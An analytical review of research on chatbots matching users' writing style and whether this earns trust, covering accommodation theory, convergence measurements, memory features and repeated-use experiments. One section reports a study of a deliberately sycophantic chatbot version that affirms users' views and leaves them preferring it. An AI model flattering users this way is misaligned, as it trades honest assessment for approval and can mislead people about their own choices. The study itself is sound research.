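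The noun scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. Where possible, Blevins kept only nouns with a synonym, so that using one would involve some choice. But the English list includes "code", "function" and "file", and an answer to a programmer's question about a function will repeat that word because of the topic. Negation has a similar problem, since "Why doesn't this work?" invites "It doesn't work because". The measure probably understates convergence on articles, because a reply of several hundred words will almost always contain "the", whatever the user wrote, which leaves little room for the score to rise.

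Blevins concludes that people accommodate chatbots much as they accommodate each other. Earlier research had found that people copied a computer's sentence structures more than a human partner's, apparently because they thought the computer had limited abilities. Blevins suggests that once a chatbot is fluent enough, people follow their ordinary conversational habits instead. Similar averages are only modest evidence for this, because the human comparisons differ by more than half. Users also matched ChatGPT on negation, which the people in the comparison collections hardly did with each other.

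### Whether convergence grows during a conversation

The studies disagree, at least about whether users converge on chatbots. Blevins ran 32 tests for a trend over successive turns, covering chatbots and users, function words and nouns, in eight languages. Ten trends were significant, but in no consistent direction. Five remained significant at a stricter cut-off of 0.01, and four of those were declines. Function-word scores were flat for the English users and in the DailyDialog and Ubuntu conversations.

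Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Blevins averaged nine categories of function word when testing for trends, so a drift in two kinds of pronoun could easily disappear in the average. The results could also both be true. As Blevins notes, if a user responds to the chatbot's wording to the same small degree at every turn, her score stays level, but her style may still end up closer to the chatbot's.

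Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (2025), report that style matching increases during conversations. They analysed PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They applied the style matching formula to 112 categories of words, covering grammar, emotion and social behaviour. In 98 categories, the trend over the conversation differed significantly from the average trend. It was above average in 58, which they count as convergence, and below average in 40.

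This is weak evidence of growth, because some categories will always be above average and others below, even if the average is flat or falling. The study also has no shuffled baseline, and its conversations average only about three and a half exchanges, which leaves very little time for a trend.

Chang and Wang's results support the finding that chatbots adapt more than users. They used Granger causality to test whether one party's previous message helped predict the other's next one. Depending on the cultural group, the user's words helped predict the model's in 47 to 81 per cent of categories, while the model's words helped predict the user's in 18 to 46 per cent. Prediction doesn't prove influence, but the difference between the two directions is large in every group.

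Chang and Wang also found differences between cultures. Models adapted in 72 per cent of categories with users from the most individualist countries, and in 64 per cent with users from the most collectivist ones. With users from countries that place few restraints on enjoyment, models adapted in 81 per cent of categories, compared with 52 per cent for the most restrained countries. The users themselves adapted in 46 per cent and 19 per cent of categories respectively. Chang and Wang describe this as reciprocity, in which users adapt more where the model does. Sample size could also explain it, because a group with more conversations will produce more significant results in both directions, even if its members adapt no more than anyone else.

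Similar content can also hide differences in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77 per cent converged in meaning, yet about 57 per cent diverged linguistically. Both can happen in the same conversation, since a one-line question often gets a page-long answer on the same subject. A user might therefore feel that the chatbot understood her even if it didn't seem to talk like her.

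### Why a chatbot converges

The evidence suggests that much of a model's tendency to converge is present before it is trained on human ratings, although that training could also teach convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Half had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. The others were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to behave like assistants.

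The researchers gave the models 2,707 existing conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn, a model took over one speaker's lines. The researchers could then compare each reply with the original human line at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

Pairing each model with each collection gave 48 comparisons. In 44 of them, the model's function words were closer to the other speaker's than those in a random line were. The models matched the length of the previous line more closely than the human did in 62.5 per cent of comparisons, and reused more of its words than the human did in 79 per cent.

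The instruction-tuned models generally converged less than the pretrained ones, although they repeated more names. One reason is that they had stylistic tendencies of their own. For example, the largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 per cent of its replies. Blevins and colleagues therefore suspect that convergence comes mainly from pretraining. Most documents keep to one style throughout, so a model trained to continue them will tend to continue in the style it is given.

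Some of the pretrained models' matching was accidental. The largest Llama model seldom used quantifiers such as "some" or "many", whether or not the previous line had one. It often matched the human lines anyway, because most of them had none either.

The experiment can't show how assistants respond to their own users, because the models were standing in for a speaker in someone else's conversation and could write only short replies. They also tended to keep that speaker's style. An assistant starting a new chat has no earlier lines to match, which may be one reason GPT-4o's first reply was so close to the user's message.

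Blevins and colleagues describe models that converge more than humans do as overconverging. That isn't necessarily overaccommodation, which depends on the recipient's judgement, as Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles stress in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* (2025). A user might like such close matching, dislike it or never notice it. None of these studies asked users what they thought of the matching, so they don't show whether it earns users' trust.

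### From one conversation to the next

Almost all of these data come from single conversations. That is enough for the first premise, because a chatbot that adapts in its first reply can do so in every new chat without remembering the user. But such a chatbot would never converge further over repeated chats.

Suppose personal pronouns make up 10 per cent of the words in a user's messages. The chatbot's default is 6 per cent, and it moves to 8 after reading her first message and stays there. Without memory, it will repeat the move from 6 to 8 in every conversation. For convergence to continue across conversations, it would have to start later ones nearer to 8 and eventually reach 9 or 10.

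To do this, the product would have to record how she writes, either by keeping her old messages or by saving a note that she is brief and never says hello. It would have to add that record to new chats on unrelated subjects. The model would then have to adjust its style to match hers, and update the record if her style changed. The product might also need to record that she writes differently to her accountant than to her sister, and determine which of them the chatbot currently resembles.

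ChatGPT's memory has some of the parts needed to converge on a user's style. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, a background process compiles memories from past chats and can include things the user never asked it to remember. In principle, it could record the user's style. But OpenAI's examples are about content, such as which underwater camera someone owns or that they prefer a quiet dinner. The closest example to style is remembering an instruction about how to respond.

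OpenAI's published results don't measure style either. According to the company's figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. A chatbot can follow a user's preferences without converging on their style, because people who write long, rambling messages may well want short answers.

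The system also limits what it stores and uses. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memory doesn't keep every detail, and that ChatGPT looks for past context when it is likely to improve a response. A user's camera model would clearly help when she is shopping for a flash, but it is less clear that her frequent use of semicolons would ever improve a response.

Personalisation settings make a chatbot's style last, but the user has to choose it. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji to December 2025. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* states that the choices apply to the current chat and to new ones. Users can also specify a tone in custom instructions. These settings can even make the chatbot's style less like the user's, for example when someone who writes curtly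 asks for more warmth. Listeners give less credit for convergence that they think a speaker was forced into, so users may give a chatbot little credit for a style they selected themselves.

Researchers have tried telling models to use memory for style. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a test prompt instructs the model to match the user's known communication style, at least in tone and level of detail, when no stored fact is relevant. This prompt is for the paper's "aggressive" personalisation condition, and the ordinary version has no such instruction. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark with simulated users, tells the model to adapt its style to the user's preferences. These prompts show that developers could ask for convergence across chats, but not that a model would keep getting closer to the user's style or that any company's product gives such an instruction.

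Users may be more likely than chatbots to carry convergence from one chat to the next, because a chatbot needs a special feature to remember the last one. IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues that people who deal with machines repeatedly start to speak in ways that machines can easily process. Ozturkcan and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens. Chen and colleagues say that only longitudinal data could show whether the pronoun shifts persist. If they do, a user's language could grow more like a chatbot's over several months even if the chatbot's language didn't change.

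Nobody seems to have published a measurement that separates these possibilities over months of use. A fairly simple one could use ChatGPT's temporary chats, where users can turn off personalisation. Volunteers could send the same opening message every month in an ordinary chat and in an unpersonalised one. Researchers would compare both first replies with samples of each volunteer's writing from before the study, so that they didn't mistake changes in the volunteer's style for convergence by the chatbot. They would also have to exclude volunteers who had chosen a tone in the settings. If stored memory makes convergence cumulative, the ordinary replies should move steadily closer to the old samples, and by more than the unpersonalised replies do.

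## Whether matching a user's style earns trust

A chatbot benefits from matching a user's style only if the user notices or feels the convergence and likes it. According to the third premise, the user must also attribute it to good intent. Researchers can test users' reactions in a single session by giving some people a chatbot that matches their style and others one that doesn't. A single session can't show whether trust grows over time, but if matching creates no goodwill in the first conversation, there is none to carry over to the second.

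### A chatbot told to match its users

In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For half of them, Kagami had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, a program counted pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar words in the user's last five messages before each reply. It used the counts to describe the user's style and instructed the language model to match it. If the user seemed informal and sociable, for example, it told the model to be casual, friendly and social. Participants didn't know which version they had.

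The experiment also varied how much say people had in the chatbot's appearance. A third saw no picture of it, a third picked one of seven animals, and the rest typed a description, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, which an image model turned into a picture.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on seven outcomes, including rapport and trust. Brandt and Wang had predicted that the adaptive style would do better, but it didn't do significantly better on any of them. People were more satisfied with the static style (p = 0.009), and found it more humanlike (p = 0.022) and more personal (p = 0.046). The differences in rapport (p = 0.093) and trust (p = 0.056) were not significant. The trust result was close to the cut-off, so a larger study might find an effect, probably in favour of the static style, since all the significant differences favoured it.

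The trust score is also hard to interpret because it averages five statements. Participants rated whether they could trust the chatbot, and whether it seemed reliable, capable, honest and concerned for their best interests. The score therefore combines performance trust with moral trust, and perceived honesty makes up only a fifth of it. If matching made the chatbot seem kinder but less capable, the average might hardly change.

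Matching may not have done any harm. When researchers test seven outcomes, one or two may look significant by chance. Brandt and Wang corrected for this in an exploratory analysis of conversation topics, but not in their main results. Applying the same correction to the seven effects of style raises the smallest p-value from 0.009 to 0.063, so none of them remains significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this kind of matching didn't help than that it did harm.

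The results for appearance are also weaker than they first seem. People who had described their own animal reported more rapport than people who had picked a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53 on a five-point scale). But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so creating a picture may have raised rapport, or picking from a small gallery may have lowered it. People with ready-made animals were more likely to talk about the AI itself, which suggests they were evaluating it rather than chatting with it. Appearance had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.089).

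### Why measured and felt adaptation came apart

The most surprising result was that participants rated the static chatbot as adapting more to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 for the adaptive version. Brandt and Wang call this a paradox, because by their measurements the adaptive version kept closer to its users' style.

But the measured advantage was small. Average style matching did not differ significantly between the two versions. They differed only in how matching changed over the conversation, declining with the static version and holding steadier with the adaptive one. The gap between them widened by 0.006 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.06 over ten turns. If personal pronouns make up 10 per cent of a user's words and 6 per cent of the chatbot's, the chatbot could gain that much by raising its share to just under 7 per cent, a change hardly anybody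 would notice.

One likely reason for the small difference is that the static version could also adapt to the user's style. Its instruction never changed, but the model still read everything the user wrote, and language models tend to continue in whatever style they find. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that could converge in the ordinary way with one that also received instructions about its tone. Those instructions were crude, since telling a model to be casual doesn't necessarily make it use articles and pronouns in the user's proportions.

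Brandt and Wang think people respond to whether a chatbot has a coherent character, and don't perceive word frequencies directly. The adaptive version could get a new instruction at every turn, so it might have been breezy in one reply and stiff in the next. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Participants rated how consistent the chatbot's style was, so the existing data could provide a first check.

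Other explanations are possible. People who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything higher, including adaptation. The extra instructions may also have made the model, the small GPT-4.1-nano, respond less closely to what the user was saying. Many people may consider a chatbot to be adapting to the way they talk if it answers the point they made.

Brandt and Wang also describe the result as overaccommodation. Underaccommodation fits the ratings better, because participants thought the adaptive chatbot was adjusting to them less. Either way, measured and perceived convergence moved in opposite directions, as they did for Thakerar and colleagues in 1982, so a researcher who infers a user's feelings from a matching score could get even the direction wrong.

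Steadier matching might work better. Brandt and Wang recommend limiting the size of each shift in style or spreading it over several turns. GPT-4o did most of its adapting in its first reply, so it might avoid the problem without these limits if its style stays the same after that.

### A friendly style that matches nobody

A chatbot can also please people without adapting to them. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, gave 312 Americans a map of an unfamiliar city and a chatbot called NAVI to help them find their embassy. One version of NAVI was warm and encouraging, while the other was brief and kept to the task. Both gave the same route one step at a time. Another 158 people followed written instructions without a chatbot.

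People who used the friendly NAVI were more satisfied with the conversation, scoring about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 96 for the direct version. Of those who used the friendly version, 76 per cent found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent of those who used the direct one. The people with written instructions did best. NAVI's style did not significantly affect how natural or helpful people found it, or whether they would rather have asked a human.

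Both versions are examples of what Communication Accommodation Theory terms maintenance, because each kept its own style with every user, so matching cannot explain the friendly version's advantage. Its warmth could, but it also commented on landmarks and repeated instructions when users seemed confused. The repetition alone could explain why more of its users found the embassy.

The result matters for the cumulative-convergence account because convergence can be hard to distinguish from warmth. If a cheerful user likes a chatbot's cheerful replies, she may be responding to the match in style or just to the cheerfulness. To separate the two, researchers would have to test whether curt users prefer a curt chatbot. Derner and colleagues instead compared the styles across all users, and they measured satisfaction rather than trust.

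They also looked at whether users adapted to NAVI. The friendly version wrote longer messages and used more positive words, but the people talking to it did neither. A broader measure of style showed no sign of adaptation either. In 15 of 37 word categories, however, NAVI's use of the category with a particular person correlated with that person's own use, usually positively. The correlation was 0.39 for numbers, 0.31 for personal pronouns and −0.23 for conjunctions. These correlations don't show who was following whom, and in a conversation about a route, both sides have reason to mention numbers.

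The direct version showed such links in 13 categories and the friendly version in only seven, so people were less satisfied with the version that showed more signs of matching. This suggests that matching matters less than tone, but it doesn't prove that matching is useless, because the versions differed in many other ways.

This experiment also has the advantage of size. Derner and colleagues note that a chatbot's style typically has small to medium effects on trust and satisfaction, and calculate that detecting an effect near the lower end of that range takes 170 to 180 people per group. Brandt and Wang had about 81 per style, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

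### Too much or too little

According to Giles and Gardikiotis, Edwards and colleagues found in 2023 that people saw overaccommodating social robots as more accommodative than underaccommodating ones, and so evaluated them more positively. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that overaccommodation may at least imply some effort to adjust. The comparison shows that people preferred too much accommodation to too little, not that they want too much. A robot can also overaccommodate without copying anyone's style, for example by explaining something at excessive length.

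Craig, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you repeat that again?*, studied voice assistants that accommodate users too much or too little, and considered whether people's judgements of what was appropriate explained their reactions. Participants only imagined the conversations, which is a reasonable way to study first impressions, but somebody imagining a patronising assistant may react differently from somebody who needs its help.

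Brandt and Wang also cite earlier work in which matching did increase perceived trustworthiness, particularly among users with a considerate, less involved way of talking. If that holds more widely, an average over all users could hide a benefit for some. A chatbot that matches a reserved user will leave her room to speak, and she may appreciate that more than the similarity in style.

McMahon's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, found no significant difference in trust between a debating chatbot that matched participants' language and one that avoided it. Average trust was 3.08 and 2.79 out of 5, respectively (p = 0.218). With only 20 participants, the thesis can't rule out a benefit from matching. Both chatbots always argued against the participant, so the matching one couldn't gain trust by agreeing. Agreement is a separate influence that other experiments vary directly.

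None of this shows that style matching reliably earns trust in a first conversation. There is little evidence for the second premise, though it may hold for some users or for steadier forms of matching.

### What the user thinks is behind it

These experiments mostly measured how people felt about a chatbot's style, and didn't vary the reason they had for thinking it wrote that way. In the theory, the reason can turn welcome behaviour into an insult. Gallois and colleagues set out the possibilities in a table in 2005. This is a simplified version, with their examples:

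| What the listener thinks is behind it | Convergence | Divergence or maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Good intent | Positive: the speaker wants to be friends | Positive: the speaker is signalling that this isn't his first language |
| Circumstances | Less positive, or negative: the speaker's role requires it | Less negative: the speaker hasn't had a chance to learn how to behave in another culture |
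| Ill intent | Negative: the speaker is making fun of the listener's accent | Negative: the speaker wants to show disdain |

A user who writes short messages without capital letters and gets replies in the same style may think the chatbot is trying to put her at ease. She may also think it does this with everybody because its developers trained it to, in which case she should feel less grateful, according to the table. If she writes in dialect or has trouble with spelling, being copied might feel like mockery. Brandt and Wang recommend that chatbots ignore typing errors and unusual slang, though their reason is that copying these would clash with the chatbot's established role.

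A user of a commercial chatbot is probably more likely to suspect salesmanship than mockery. She might decide that the company wants her to feel at home so she will renew her subscription. The table includes only two parties, so it doesn't cover whether she should hold the company's self-interested motive against the chatbot.

People give less credit and less blame for behaviour they attribute to circumstances. If a user attributes most of a chatbot's behaviour to its training, she shouldn't be very grateful when it matches her style or very offended when it doesn't. Convergence should therefore make less difference with a chatbot than with a person. The weak effects in the experiments are consistent with this, but also with people not noticing the matching.

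Gallois and colleagues also say that when behaviour follows a norm, people are more likely to attribute it to circumstances and they judge it less strongly. They cite a 1984 study by Ball and colleagues, which found that in settings with strict norms, such as a job interview, listeners judged speakers by whether they kept to those norms, and convergence in itself made no difference.

Users may have similar expectations of chatbots. If they expect an assistant to be polite and fairly formal, the static Kagami met that expectation, and a very casual Kagami may have broken it. As people get used to chatbots that copy their style, they may come to expect this too, and give chatbots even less credit for it.

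### Effort and choice

According to the 1987 version of the theory, listeners appreciate convergence most when they think the speaker made a real effort and did so by choice. The French-Canadian speaker with halting English met both conditions, but a chatbot seems to meet neither.

Effort and choice matter partly because they make convergence informative. The student from Liverpool softens her accent for some people and not others, so when she does it, the listener learns something about her attitude to him. If a chatbot would match anyone's style, including that of someone who had just insulted it, a user can't learn anything about its attitude to them from the match.

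A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how much difference this makes. Let a person who likes you converge 80 per cent of the time, and a person who doesn't converge 20 per cent of the time. If you think at first that there is an even chance that someone likes you, and they then converge, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If a chatbot converges 95 per cent of the time whatever its attitude to you, supposing it has one, the same calculation gives 0.5, the probability you started with. Its convergence is therefore no evidence of whether it means well.

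A user may still credit the developers, who chose to make the effort, and conclude that they care about making their product pleasant to use. She might then trust the company more, though she might also think it was only trying to sell her something.

She could also value the result without thinking about motives. In the theory, speakers converge partly to make themselves easier to understand. Brandt and Wang cite a study in which a chatbot that aligned its language with users' reduced the workload they felt. Someone who finds a chatbot easy to work with might reasonably consider it competent. That would be performance trust, which she can have without believing the chatbot is sincere.

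Finally, she may credit the chatbot with effort it didn't make. If Giles and Gardikiotis are right about the overaccommodating robots, appearing to try is enough to make people think better of a machine. People would then be judging the robot by what its behaviour would mean in a person, regardless of how much effort it took the robot.

Researchers could test the third premise by adapting the 1976 experiment of Simard and colleagues to chatbots. All participants would use the same chatbot, which would match their style. Some would read that its developers designed it to do this to make its answers easier to follow, and others would read that the purpose was to keep users subscribed. If both groups trusted the chatbot equally, users' explanations for the matching would matter much less than the theory implies.

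### Treating a machine as a person

Social response theory gives a reason to expect that result. It holds that people apply social norms to technology with humanlike features, even when they know it is artificial. In a 1990s experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They were being polite, although people in these studies denied that computers call for politeness.

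If people react to convergence in the same way, a user might warm to a chatbot that writes like her without deciding that it has good intentions. During the conversation, she might not consider whether it chose to match her style or made an effort to do so. Asking her afterwards whether she thinks the chatbot means well would also be of little use, because what people say about machines can differ from how they treat them.

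But people can be polite to a computer without trusting it. Politeness takes almost no effort, and people are polite even to strangers they don't trust. The theory also doesn't imply that people respond to a machine as strongly as they would to a person, and experiments with labels suggest that they don't.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it.

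*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that people rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. AI wrote every reply in its nine studies, which included more than 6,000 people. When participants suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI, they rated the reply lower. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

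That pattern fits the theory's emphasis on motive. Whether a reply comes from someone who cares about the user matters little when she asks how to reset a router, but a great deal when the reply says "I'm so sorry you're going through this". The third premise may therefore be weakest in emotional conversations, where a user has most reason to want rapport.

These studies varied whether a reply was labeled as AI or human, not how closely it matched the participant's style, so they don't show that convergence fails when people know they are talking to AI. They also measured feeling heard, which is closer to rapport than to trust. Chatbot users normally know they are talking to AI, which may make them respond less favorably to everything a chatbot writes while leaving some benefit from matching. To test this, researchers would have to vary the label and the matching in the same experiment and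 see whether matching helps less under an AI label than under a human one.

Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that the distance between user and machine might change. Someone who has worked with an assistant for a long time could come to think of the two of them as a unit, "myself and my assistant". According to the theory, people judge members of their own group more generously, so the user might give the assistant credit that they wouldn't give to software in general.

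### When the user chooses the style

How users respond to style matching also depends heavily on who decides that the chatbot should adapt. Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish personalisation, in which the system adapts without the user's knowledge, from customisation, in which the user selects the features. They cite a proposal by Sundar and Marathe that people who are skilled with digital technology prefer customisation, while less skilled people prefer personalisation. If so, the same hidden matching could please one user and annoy another who would rather have chosen the setting herself.

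When a chatbot covertly adapts to a user, she has little reason to give it credit for adapting, because she doesn't know that it has. She may simply find it easy to talk to. If she later learns that it has been analysing how she writes, she may wonder what else it does without telling her.

Customisation avoids that surprise, though a style the user asked for isn't a sign of goodwill. Users may still like the chatbot more, because people tend to value things they helped make. Brandt and Wang use this idea to explain the higher rapport among people who had described their own animal. But those people customised a picture, not a writing style, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would respond differently to a style they chose than to the same style applied covertly.

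Brandt and Wang favour making adaptation visible, for instance with a small indicator or a dial for adjusting style, and letting users switch mimicry off. They argue that covert mimicry can simulate care and make it harder for people to judge how much trust a system deserves. But showing the adaptation might undermine the third premise, because the indicator reminds users that a program is matching their style automatically, which is the explanation least likely to make them think the chatbot means well.

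## Whether trust grows over repeated conversations

Matching a user's style has done little to earn trust in single conversations. The fourth premise of the cumulative-convergence account could still be true, because it concerns later conversations, where the user's favourable judgement is supposed to carry over and grow with repetition. A benefit too small to detect after ten minutes might add up over a month, and some users may need several conversations to notice how a chatbot writes.

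The main controlled studies of repeated use last between five days and four weeks. None varied how closely a chatbot matched its users' style, and only one included a full trust questionnaire. The rest measured related feelings, such as closeness, liking and being understood. They can't test the premise directly, but they show whether these feelings grow, including with a chatbot that remembers nothing about the user.

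### Other reasons for trust to grow

Trust could grow without any convergence. People tend to like a tune or a face more after encountering it several times, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. A chatbot's replies also get easier to read once a user knows where it usually puts the answer, and people tend to find easy text more pleasant and more believable. The user may also have learned from experience that the chatbot's answers are usually right, which is a good reason to believe the next one.

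Users' opinion of a chatbot usually falls as its novelty wears off. For example, someone who loved its jokes in the first week may be tired of them by the fourth.

Average trust can even rise when nobody's trust has changed. Suppose ten people use a chatbot, and five of them trust it at 80 out of 100 and five at 40. The average is 60. If three of the less trusting users stop using it, the average among the remaining seven is about 69. A survey of long-standing users would show the higher average because it would miss everyone who had left.

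These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Over repeated conversations | If the style suddenly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative convergence | Rapport grows faster with a chatbot that matches the user | Rapport falls, because the chatbot no longer matches the user |
| Mere exposure | Liking grows with any tolerable chatbot | Liking dips, then grows again |
| Ease of processing | Replies feel easier and more believable as the format becomes familiar | Belief dips until users learn the new format |
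| Track record | Trust follows the quality of the answers, up or down | Nothing changes unless the answers get better or worse |
| Fading novelty | Enthusiasm wears off | Enthusiasm may return for a while |
| Dropout | The average rises, but individuals stay the same | Unhappy users leave, and the average among the rest holds up |

### Feeling understood by a chatbot with no memory

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. The longest lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some used no AI and only filled in surveys. The others had 12 conversations with a chatbot, four a week, about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting their sleep or refusing to help someone.

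The chatbot had three versions, all running on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tended to affirm people by default, the researchers had it revise each neutral reply to remove any validating language.

People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. It also grew with the neutral version, but more slowly, and both increases were small. Everything else the researchers measured after each session, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

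The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot had no more information about a user in the twelfth session than in the first. The growth therefore can't have come from the chatbot gradually learning to write like the user. The three versions also had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the faster growth with the sycophantic version more likely came from agreement with users' views than from style matching.

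Convergence could still have played a part. GPT-4o does most of its adapting in its first reply, so it may have matched each user afresh in every session. Users, who do remember earlier sessions, could then have carried goodwill from one to the next. Identical instructions also don't guarantee identical style. Removing the validating phrases probably made the neutral version sound cooler, and the researchers checked how much each version validated people but not how closely it matched their writing. Another possible explanation is that people got better at explaining their problems to a chatbot and so got more relevant replies.

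Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure trust or perceived honesty. Their closest measure was a weekly question about whether people would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 per cent of it, and being more certain of one's views accounted for none. Asking for advice implies some trust, but people also ask for advice from those they expect to agree with them.

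The sycophantic version had few wider benefits. Its users felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, and were no more willing to admit they might be wrong. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

The single-session studies suggest that much of the effect is there from the first conversation. In one, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information about equally from both. In another, 391 people discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support, by about half a standard deviation, and on validation, by almost three-quarters, but didn't find it more informative. In a third, with 592 people,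 those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough.

Finally, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent. People who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Evidently, people do not always want to keep talking to the chatbot they consider most objective.

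### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

In a longer experiment, people felt less understood as time went on. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their wellbeing and half debated government policy. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. At one extreme it joked, expressed feelings and tried to befriend the user, and at the other it was formal and distant.

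In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. Fading novelty could explain the fall and mere exposure the rise, but neither easily explains both. People may have got used to whichever version they had.

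These chatbots had a fixed warm style, which the model kept in tests with simulated users even when the user asked for a different one. In Communication Accommodation Theory, this is maintenance, so the experiment shows how the appeal of friendliness changes over a month. A chatbot that matched each user might hold their interest for longer. Still, the result suggests that single-session studies could make a pleasant style look better than it would after a month. In the numerical illustration, the gap between the two chatbots widens over the first few conversations, but in this experiment the gap between warm and cold chatbots shrank from the start.

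The researchers also found that people liked moderate warmth best and that the warmest setting put them off. Giles and Smith's listeners had likewise preferred partial convergence.

Every Friday, participants rated whether they felt connected to the chatbot, and whether it understood them and was aware of their thoughts and feelings. The combined score fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. It isn't clear why Kirk and colleagues found a decline where Ibrahim's group found growth. Kirk and colleagues collected their first ratings after a week of use, so they would have missed an early rise. Their study also had shorter conversations, half of them about policy, and used a different model, Llama 3.1. Repeated use does not reliably make people feel more understood.

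People's attachment to the chatbot did grow. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. People can evidently become attached to a chatbot while finding it less engaging and feeling less understood by it. They might also become attached to one they don't believe, but this study had no trust scale.

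### Whether remembering the user helps

If a chatbot builds rapport by adapting more and more to a user, rapport should grow faster when the chatbot remembers the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you* (2026). The 992 participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities.

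Users' feelings of closeness to the non-personalised chatbot rose by 0.15 points a day, and they didn't rise significantly faster with either personalised version. Ratings of competence and usefulness didn't rise significantly faster with personalisation either, but users rated both personalised versions as clearly more tailored to them.

Memory may still have had a modest benefit. Closeness grew by an estimated 0.03 points a day more with memory, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.09, so it could have grown up to 60 per cent faster. It is unlikely to have grown twice as fast, as rapport does at first with the converging chatbot in the numerical illustration. But the summaries and profiles mostly gave the chatbot information about people's lives, which didn't necessarily bring its style closer to theirs.

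After the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions than from the plain one. This included the version with memory, which had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra personalisation instructions may have been responsible. Brandt and Wang's adaptive chatbot also had extra instructions, and it did no better than their plain version.

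Memory made little difference over four weeks either. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, half of the chatbots had access to summaries of earlier conversations. People noticed, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without. But they didn't find the chatbots with summaries more engaging, likeable or helpful, and thought of them as only slightly more like a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did, so users can mistake friendliness for adaptation.

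Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already had a relationship with a chatbot on the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. Participants talked once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot that could draw on their previous chats. The researchers compared participants' ratings of Study Bot with those they had given their own companions.

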